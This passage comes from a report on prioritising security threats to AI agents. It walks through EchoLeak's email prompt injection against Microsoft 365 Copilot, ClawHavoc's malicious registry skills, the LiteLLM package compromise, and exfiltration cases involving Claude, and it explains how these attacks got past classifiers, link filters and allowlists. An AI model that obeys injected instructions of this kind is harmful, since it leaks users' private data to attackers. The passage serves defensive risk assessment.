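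The gap can cause errors in triage. The first step in the invoicing company's decision tree is to determine whether attackers are using a flaw. If staff check only KEV, they will put a malicious skill in the "none known" row even while it is stealing passwords. With outside access and serious harm, the recommended action would then be "scheduled" instead of "immediate". A missing KEV entry doesn't show that attackers aren't using a skill, so staff should also check registry removals, security reports and their own logs.

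### EchoLeak: prompt injection through an email

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and documents. The attacker only had to send the employee an email, and the employee didn't need to open it or click anything.

The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were for the human recipient. This wording got past the classifier Microsoft used to detect injected instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with genuine company documents, which put the attacker's text in the same input as the private data. An attacker could make retrieval more likely by covering many subjects in one long email.

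Copilot could read the same messages and files as the employee, so the attacker needed no password. The attacker's instructions were for Copilot to find the most sensitive information in its input and put it into the web address of an image. The browser would then automatically request the image, sending the data out with the request.

Two other defences should have stopped this. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but the researchers found an approved Microsoft service that would pass the request on to their server. The attack worked only because the researchers got through all of these defences in sequence.

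The employee would have had difficulty detecting the attack, since they had asked an ordinary question and might have seen nothing alarming in the answer. Microsoft was in a better position because it ran the service. It assigned the flaw CVE-2025-32711, with a Critical severity score of 9.3, and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

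EchoLeak is a demonstrated attack with no known victims. It is good evidence that a prompt injection can steal data from a widely used product and that several partial defences can fail together, but it does not show how often criminals use such attacks. OWASP's Agentic Top 10 uses it as the example for its first entry, which may lead readers to think it was a criminal incident.

An attack can also easily fit more than one category. Microsoft describes EchoLeak as AI command injection that lets an attacker disclose information, so a classifier could reasonably file it under prompt injection or information disclosure. EPSS can score EchoLeak because it has a CVE number, but without evidence of exploitation it doesn't qualify for KEV.

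### ClawHavoc: malicious skills on a registry

In early February 2026, Koi Security reported that it had checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones (11.9%). It attributed 335 of them to one criminal campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

Almost anyone could publish to the registry. The attackers uploaded skills that looked useful, including cryptocurrency tools and YouTube utilities, and gave some of them names similar to ClawHub's own. Their documentation looked professional, but in a "prerequisites" section they told users to install another program before the skill would work.

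On Windows, the instructions led to a password-protected archive, which is harder for antivirus software to inspect. On a Mac, the instructions were to paste a command into the terminal. The command downloaded Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent to steal browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other private files.

The malware had the authority of the person who ran it, so an attacker could gain access to a developer's accounts even if the developer's agent had few permissions. The attacker also didn't need to trick a model, because a person could follow the installation instructions directly. Testing whether an agent resists prompt injection would therefore miss an important part of the risk. A rule against installing any program required by a skill's instructions would have been a more direct defence.

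Koi found the campaign by examining the registry, not by tracing complaints from victims. The attackers aimed live malware at ordinary users, so this was an incident in the strict sense. But no reliable public count of victims exists. The number of downloads can't be used as one, because people may download a skill without following its instructions.

By mid-February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills in a registry that had grown to more than 10,700. The count had more than doubled, but the malicious share had fallen from 11.9% to about 7.7% because the registry had grown faster.

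OWASP's figure of 1,184 is higher still, while Snyk's much lower figure of 76 includes only the skills its staff had time to confirm. Removals and new uploads could also have changed ClawHub between the counts. None of the totals measures attacks or victims.

### LiteLLM: a tampered package

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets software use many companies' language models through one interface. Many agent frameworks depend on it. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages.

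LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner in their automated build process. A group called TeamPCP had compromised Trivy a few days earlier. The attackers then used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions under LiteLLM's real name, so users who trusted LiteLLM had no reason to suspect them. Companies that hadn't chosen LiteLLM could also be exposed, because other packages installed it.

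The altered code ran with the permissions of the program that loaded it and did not need a model to follow any instructions. In version 1.82.8, the attackers added a file that made the code run whenever Python started on the machine, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. The code searched for SSH keys, cloud passwords and settings files, encrypted what it found and sent it to a look-alike web address. If it found access to Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers, it tried to spread further.

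A mistake in the malicious code helped expose the attack by making Python start more and more copies of itself until the computer ran out of memory. A developer at FutureSearch noticed when his machine stopped working and traced the problem to LiteLLM, which an MCP tool server running in his code editor had installed automatically. Without the mistake, the attack might have remained hidden for much longer.

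PyPI blocked the altered versions within hours. A company that waited a day before installing any new release would have avoided them, and the altered Cline package too. Waiting also delays security fixes, but a company can make exceptions for urgent ones after someone has checked them.

This case has confirmed victims. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, said it was one of thousands of companies affected. That number is much less certain than Mercor's report that it was affected itself, because it had no obvious way to count the other victims. Claw Times lists the breach as affecting AI research laboratories. ReversingLabs has since reported the arrest of alleged members of TeamPCP.

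### Researchers' demonstrations and criminal use

| Case | Who attacked | What is known about victims | What a count might record |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Researchers | Microsoft said there were none | One vulnerability |
| ClawHavoc | Criminals | They targeted real users, but the number of victims is unknown | 341, 824 or 1,184 skills, or one campaign |
| LiteLLM | Criminals | Mercor confirmed that it was affected | Two package versions, or one compromise |

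Researchers can show that an attack is possible before it harms anyone, and can explain each step because they designed it. Criminal cases show that someone considered an attack worth the effort. They also reveal practical details that laboratory researchers might miss, such as the memory fault that exposed the LiteLLM attack.

Many lists mix attacks in the wild with weaknesses that someone has found. Claw Times's summary, for example, describes active exploitation of Flowise, but its GrafanaGhost entry describes only a way to steal data through prompt injection in the AI features of Grafana, a tool for monitoring computer systems. A team that counts both as incidents will make criminal prompt injection look more common than the evidence supports.

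Criminals do use prompt injection. The Cline compromise began with it, if SafeDep is right, and the July campaign that Zenity described also relied on it. A count of prompt injection incidents could miss both cases because their most visible feature was a tampered package or skill.

### Where counts and cases disagree

The sources differ most on prompt injection. OWASP's voters ranked it first, but it falls outside the top ten in OWASP's incident data, and the best-known case has no known victims. The Cline case suggests that part of this difference comes from how incidents are labeled. A team that classifies such an attack only by how it ended will invest in package checks and leave the agent that reads issues exposed.

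The case evidence for supply-chain compromise is stronger than its fourth place in OWASP's ranking might suggest. The LiteLLM compromise has identifiable malicious files, a date and a victim that came forward. Supply-chain attacks tend to leave better public evidence than prompt injection even if both are equally common, because researchers around the world can examine the same tampered package, while an injected email may exist only in one company's mailbox.

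There are many confirmed examples of malicious skills, but almost no reliable information about how many people they harmed. OWASP's LLM list has no separate entry for them, so someone using it could easily overlook them. Koi's count of 824 is large enough that someone relying on it could rank them first.

Cases are most useful when a team checks whether the same sequence of events could happen in its own systems. At the invoicing company, the closest equivalent to EchoLeak would be an agent with access to the database password reading a hostile issue. The closest equivalent to ClawHavoc would be a developer following installation instructions on one of 200 laptops, and the closest to LiteLLM would be an automatic package update on the twelve build servers. For each case, the company can look for the control that would have stopped the attack and test whether it works.

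The company should also check whether it would have detected each attack. If it logs package installations but not the issues its agents read, its records could show several supply-chain incidents and no prompt injections, even if prompt injections had also occurred.

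## Revising a ranking as evidence arrives

To judge whether an attack like EchoLeak or the LiteLLM compromise could happen to it, a team needs to know what its agents read, hold and can change. So it makes sense to list these for each agent first, rank the threats from that list, and revise the ranking when the list or the evidence changes. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) describes established best practices for assessing agent risk as limited.

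### An exposure inventory

OWASP lists the lack of an authoritative tool inventory as a key risk of tool misuse, because a company can't control tools it doesn't know about. Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, recommends mapping the whole workflow, including data sources, models and knowledge bases, before classifying risks.

To rank three threats, a team needs five entries for each agent. The invoicing company might fill them in like this:

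| | Email assistant | Coding agent | Internal payroll agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted inputs | Every incoming email | Public issues, web pages | None intended |
| Private data | Customer emails and invoices | Source code, the developer's SSH keys | Salaries and bank details |
| Outward channels | Sends email | Posts comments, contacts any website | None intended |
| Installed skills | None | Skills from a public registry | None |
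| Permissions | Send and delete email | Run commands as the developer | Read records, answer staff questions |

The words "none intended" need checking. The payroll agent reads only internal documents, but if one is an expenses claim with a supplier's PDF attached, an outsider wrote part of what the agent reads.

Channels that can carry data out are even easier to miss. *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection by the software developer Simon Willison, includes several attacks that used a channel the vendor had approved. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, could contact only a short list of websites, but the list included Anthropic's own service. Researchers hid instructions that made the agent upload a user's files to the attacker's account on that service. In another case, Salesforce's list of approved image sources still included a domain whose registration had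 expired, so researchers bought it.

The inventory should also record how often an agent can take each action. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hostile log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is within the agent's permissions, but together they keep the service offline. "May restart the service twice an hour" is therefore a more useful entry than "may restart the service".

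Finally, the team should check which protections are switched on. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that OpenClaw can run each session's tools in a separate container, but only if the user enables this, and that OpenClaw's own documentation describes the container as an imperfect boundary.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison, who helped coin the term "prompt injection", devised a quick test of exposure. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he warns that an attacker can easily steal data through any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Invariant Labs calls much the same combination a toxic flow.

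The email assistant and the coding agent fail the test. The payroll agent passes if its two "none intended" entries are correct. An agent that passes can later fail even if nobody changes the agent itself, because tool servers encourage users to combine tools from different sources. A vendor that has secured its own product can't do much about a tool the customer adds alongside it.

Willison advises removing one of the three conditions, usually the agent's ability to send data out, because that reduces its usefulness least. OpenAI did this with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT option that limits outgoing network requests. Hostile text can still reach the model and spoil an answer, but the attacker has much more trouble extracting data.

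He openly distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker will look for the other 5%. Removing a condition can also fail. Claude's web tool blocked addresses that the model had composed itself, which should have stopped Claude from putting private data into a link. A researcher, Ayush Paul, built a site with a separate link for each letter and got Claude to spell out the user's name by clicking through them. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

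The trifecta's main limit is that it covers only data theft. An agent with no private data and no way to send messages could still follow an injected instruction to delete a production database.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the test to cover that kind of damage. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
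- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. For an email assistant, Meta suggests three ways to comply: accept email only from trusted senders (which removes A), keep real data away from the agent (B), or have someone check each draft to an unfamiliar recipient (C). An agent can also move between combinations. It might browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

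Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, likes the rule but objected to Meta's original diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent with A and C can still do harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any system that matters, so an agent without B can't change anything important. Meta then relabelled the pairs "lower risk".

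Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but the team still has to decide which systems matter. The invoicing company might well decide that its public issue tracker doesn't matter. It could change its mind if an injected instruction made the issue-sorting agent post phishing links under the company's name.

Supervision may also be much weaker than the rule assumes. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, describes a study published by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous permission request among the ordinary ones. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic reports that its automated check would have blocked 89% of these actions. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but people who approve requests all day plausibly stop reading them. Meta also cautions that users may confirm a warning without thinking.

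Both tests concern prompt injection, so a team that passes them learns little about malicious skills or tampered packages, which don't depend on outside text reaching the agent.

### Three agents, three orders

For the email assistant, prompt injection comes first because anyone can send it an email, and it can read the whole mailbox and send messages. Supply-chain compromise comes second because an attacker who took over the software connecting the assistant to the mailbox would get the same access. Malicious skills come last because the assistant has no skills.

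For the coding agent, malicious skills probably come first. Developers install them from a public registry, and one bad skill can steal everything on a laptop. The agent also reads public issues, which exposes it to prompt injection, but it runs on a recent model that resists most attacks in coding tests, so injection ranks second. Supply-chain compromise would rank higher if the company didn't wait a week before installing new package versions.

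The payroll agent has almost no contact with outsiders, so an attacker would most likely get in through a component the company already trusts, such as a monthly update from the supplier. Prompt injection ranks second because of the expenses claims, and malicious skills rank last again.

A single company-wide ranking would be wrong for at least two of these agents. If the company has to choose where to spend one budget, it needs a common unit for comparing them.

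### Ranking by expected yearly loss

Money is one possible unit. The expected yearly loss is the number of times a year an attack should succeed, on average, multiplied by the cost of each success. Suppose a small company that makes booking software has produced these estimates, all of them invented:

| Threat | Calculation | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 attempts × 1% succeed × $20,000 | **$20,000** |
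| Malicious skills | 40 installs × 0.3% malicious × 60% work × $250,000 | $18,000 |
| Supply-chain compromise | 2% chance × $500,000 | $10,000 |

Many teams use a simpler method, rating likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 each. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) multiplies the two ratings and classes 1 or 2 as low risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high. It uses the product only to look up a category, because the ratings are ordinal, like AIVSS scores. The booking company could reasonably rate prompt injection as likely but mild (3 × 1), malicious skills as moderate on both (2 × 2), and supply-chain compromise as unlikely but severe (1 × 3). All three would be medium, so the categories wouldn't help the company choose between them.

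Dollar estimates separate the threats, although the $2,000 gap between prompt injection and malicious skills is far too small to rely on. They also help security teams see which assumption to argue about.

### Revising the ranking after 300 failed attacks

The company's least reliable estimate is probably the 1% success rate for injection, so it hires testers to attack its agent 300 times. Every attack fails, so the true rate now seems likely to be lower than 1%, though it is unlikely to be zero.

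A Beta distribution is a convenient way to work out how much lower. It describes uncertainty about a rate with two numbers, which work roughly like a count of successes and a count of failures. The best single estimate is the first number divided by the sum of both. The company's starting belief is Beta(1, 99), as if it had already seen one success in 100 attempts:

1 / (1 + 99) = 1%

It then adds the 300 failures to the second number, which gives Beta(1, 399):

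1 / (1 + 399) = 0.25%

The company began with evidence equivalent to 100 attempts, then collected results from 300 more attacks, all of which failed. Its estimate therefore drops to a quarter of what it was, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 400. If one of the 300 attacks had succeeded, the estimate would have been 2 in 400, or 0.5%.

At 0.25%, the expected loss from injection is $5,000, and malicious skills now rank first. The company responds by cutting new skill installs from 40 a year to 10.

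| Threat | First estimate | After the tests | After cutting installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | **$20,000** | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Malicious skills | $18,000 | **$18,000** | $4,500 |
| Supply-chain compromise | $10,000 | $10,000 | **$10,000** |

Supply-chain compromise ends up ranked first, although nothing about it has changed. The tests changed what the company knew about injection but left its agent just as vulnerable, whereas cutting installs reduced the danger itself.

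Whether supply-chain compromise should get the next dollar depends on what the available fixes cost, as well as on its first-place ranking. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) lists four responses to a risk: avoid it, transfer it, reduce it or accept it. A rare $500,000 loss is a good candidate for transfer, usually through insurance, but the company could also reduce the risk cheaply by waiting a few days before installing new package versions.

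### How easily the order could be wrong

Even if every other input is correct, the Beta(1, 399) distribution leaves about a 14% chance that the true success rate is above 0.5%, in which case injection would cost more than supply-chain compromise.

The update also assumes that the 300 attacks were independent. If the testers tried 30 ideas ten times each, and each idea tended to work every time or never, they would have closer to 30 independent results than 300. The estimate would then fall only to 1 in 130, or 0.77%, and injection would cost about $15,400, enough to return it to first place after the cut in installs. The company would also get 0.77% from 300 independent tests if it had based its original 1% on ten successes in 1,000 attempts, because an estimate based on more data changes less when new results arrive.

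A bigger worry is that real attackers may be better than the testers. Willison describes a 2025 study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences. The attack success rates previously reported for most of the defences were near zero, but adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

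Claude Code's auto mode shows how a new kind of attack can distort an updated estimate. Auto mode withstood all 720 attempts in a test Anthropic commissioned, but wunderwuzzi then found an attack that usually worked. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports three successes in five runs for one version of the attack, and three in five and four in five for two configurations of another. A team that started at Beta(1, 99) and added all of these results would arrive at 11 in 835, or 1.3%, which is much too high for the attacks in the first test and much too low for wunderwuzzi's. A Beta estimate describes a single rate, so a team that discovers a new kind of attack should give it a separate line in the ranking.

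The choice of test matters at least as much as the number of attempts. Attacks against Du and colleagues' defence succeeded 16.5% of the time on one benchmark and at most 1.4% of the time on three others, although the models also differed. For the booking company, those rates would mean losses of $330,000 and at most $28,000 a year.

Willison would probably object to the whole calculation, since he considers even 99% a failing grade in security. His objection is strong when an attacker can practise on a copy of the same product and use only what works, because the success rate in tests then doesn't predict the success rate in real attacks. It is weaker when a company wants to divide a limited budget among the threats, because the company has to compare them whether or not it estimates them.

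#### A range that reverses the order

Malicious skills rank last in the final column, but this depends on the assumption that 0.3% of skills are malicious, and published estimates go as high as 4.4%. The table varies one input at a time. The range for injection is the middle 90% of a Beta(1, 399) distribution, and the range for supply-chain compromise is a guess.

| Input | Range | Expected yearly loss |
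|---|---|---|
| Injection success rate | 0.013% to 0.75% | $260 to $15,000 |
| Share of skills that are malicious | 0.3% to 4.4% | $4,500 to **$66,000** |
| Chance of a supply-chain compromise | 0.5% to 4% | $2,500 to $20,000 |

Malicious skills rank above supply-chain compromise once more than about 0.67% of skills are malicious. Snyk's figure of 1.9% is well above that and would put the loss at $28,500. The order of the three threats therefore depends mostly on this share, and scanners report different values for it.

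*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis, which shows where more evidence would help most. Here, the company can have someone read the ten skills it plans to install, which might take a day or two, so it doesn't need a better estimate for the whole registry.

The same paper predicts that estimates of quantities will often deserve attention before estimates of probabilities, because a quantity has no upper limit. For example, if the booking company actually faces 1,000 attempts a year rather than the estimated 100, injection costs it $50,000 a year even at the lower success rate.

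All the inputs to a ranking are uncertain at once. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing a value for each input from its range, ranking the threats, and repeating the process thousands of times. A result such as "malicious skills ranked first in 60% of runs" is a better basis for a decision than a single ranking because it shows how uncertain the order is. Its accuracy still depends on the ranges the team entered.

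#### Rare losses and quiet years

An expected loss can hide how uneven the losses are. With a 2% chance each year of losing $500,000, the company loses nothing in 49 years out of 50. The expected loss also depends heavily on the size of the worst case. If one supply-chain compromise in ten would cost $10 million instead, because tampered code reached customers, the expected loss would rise from $10,000 to $29,000 a year. The company can't learn the cost of the worst case from its own history, and a small company might not survive a loss that large.

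There was also little history of very large losses from prompt injection. In September 2025, the Economist quoted Willison as saying that nobody had yet had millions of dollars stolen this way, though he thought it was only a matter of time.

A quiet year, with no incidents noticed, is only weak evidence that the risk is low. At the original 1%, the company should expect one successful injection a year. If it would notice every success, the chance of a quiet year is still about 37%, so having one is mildly reassuring. If it would notice only one success in ten, the chance is about 90%, and the company has learned almost nothing. OWASP's defence effect presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. For supply-chain compromise, a quiet year is 98% likely if the yearly risk is 2% and still 90% likely if the risk is 10%.

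A team should lower its estimate of a threat's likelihood after a year without reported incidents only if it has tested whether it can detect such attacks, for example by running a harmless one and seeing whether anyone notices.

### Events that should trigger a review

OWASP says teams should reassess their agents on a regular schedule, such as quarterly or annually, and after a material change to the system or a significant change in the threat landscape. Material changes include new agents, tools, models, memory stores and outside integrations. OWASP also asks teams to consider how components interact. For instance, a new tool that reads web pages might complete the lethal trifecta.

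Five events would justify an immediate review of the booking company's ranking. The examples start from the final column of that ranking and use invented changes.

| Event | What to revise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers exploit a component the company uses | Respond first, then raise the estimate | The threat goes to the front of the queue, whatever its expected loss |
| An agent gets a new permission | The harm from each success | The agent can now issue refunds, so each successful injection costs $100,000. Injection rises from $5,000 to $25,000 |
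| A skill changes | The number of installs | All ten skills update once, which counts as ten more installs. Skills rise from $4,500 to $9,000 |
| The company upgrades its model | The injection success rate | The 300 tests no longer apply, so the rate returns to 1%. Injection rises to $20,000 |
| A control fails | Whatever the control was holding down | Someone switches off the delay on new packages, and the chance of a compromise doubles. Supply chain rises to $20,000 |

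After a model upgrade, repeating the tests is better than arguing about how much credit to keep from the old ones. The company could reasonably keep some, since newer models usually resist injection better.

A control can fail without anyone noticing. RATION, the defence built by Du and colleagues, records how many tool calls an agent normally makes for a type of task and intervenes when a session exceeds the 95th percentile of that record. About one in 20 harmless sessions will exceed any one such limit, so a single alert shouldn't lead a team to revise the ranking, but a sudden run of alerts should prompt someone to check whether a filter has stopped working.

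Most security news doesn't call for a review. The ranking's inputs stay the same after a new survey of what worries executives, a second article about a campaign the team has already counted, a scan of a registry the company doesn't use, or an injected email that the filter blocked as intended. An unconfirmed scanner finding should go through triage first. If a researcher's demonstration works against the same product and configuration that the company uses, the team should try it on its own agent that week. Otherwise, it can wait for the quarterly review.

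Teams also need a ranking that doesn't change with every small revision to an estimate. The booking company's final estimates for injection and skills are $5,000 and $4,500, and a slightly different guess about either could reverse their order. Treating estimates within a factor of two as tied would stop staff from changing projects every month. The threshold is arbitrary, but a team that chooses one in advance will at least apply it consistently.

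### Recording the reasons

OWASP suggests recording each score in the company's risk register, with the reasoning behind it and the potential impact. It adds that organisations that delay structured documentation often repeat costly discoveries. A score recorded without its reasoning is especially hard to revise, because nobody can tell which new facts should change it.

The booking company's entry after its 300 tests might look like this:

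| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Malicious skills replace prompt injection in first place |
| Evidence | 300 attacks on the coding agent with its current model, no successes |
| Revised input | Injection success rate, from 1% to 0.25% |
| Doubts | Hired testers had one week, and some attacks were similar |
| What would reverse it | A model upgrade, a new permission, or one attack that works reliably |
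| Action | Cut skill installs from 40 a year to 10 |
| Owner and next review | Head of engineering, in three months |

The line about what would reverse the decision is probably the most useful. People write it before they have a stake in defending the new ranking, and it gives later readers something specific to look for.

Recording numbers also lets the company find out that it was wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* makes this argument against words such as "significantly", which later events can't easily contradict. At a success rate of 0.25%, the booking company expects one successful injection every four years. Finding two in the first year would have less than a 3% chance under that estimate, so the company should suspect the estimate before attributing the result to bad luck.
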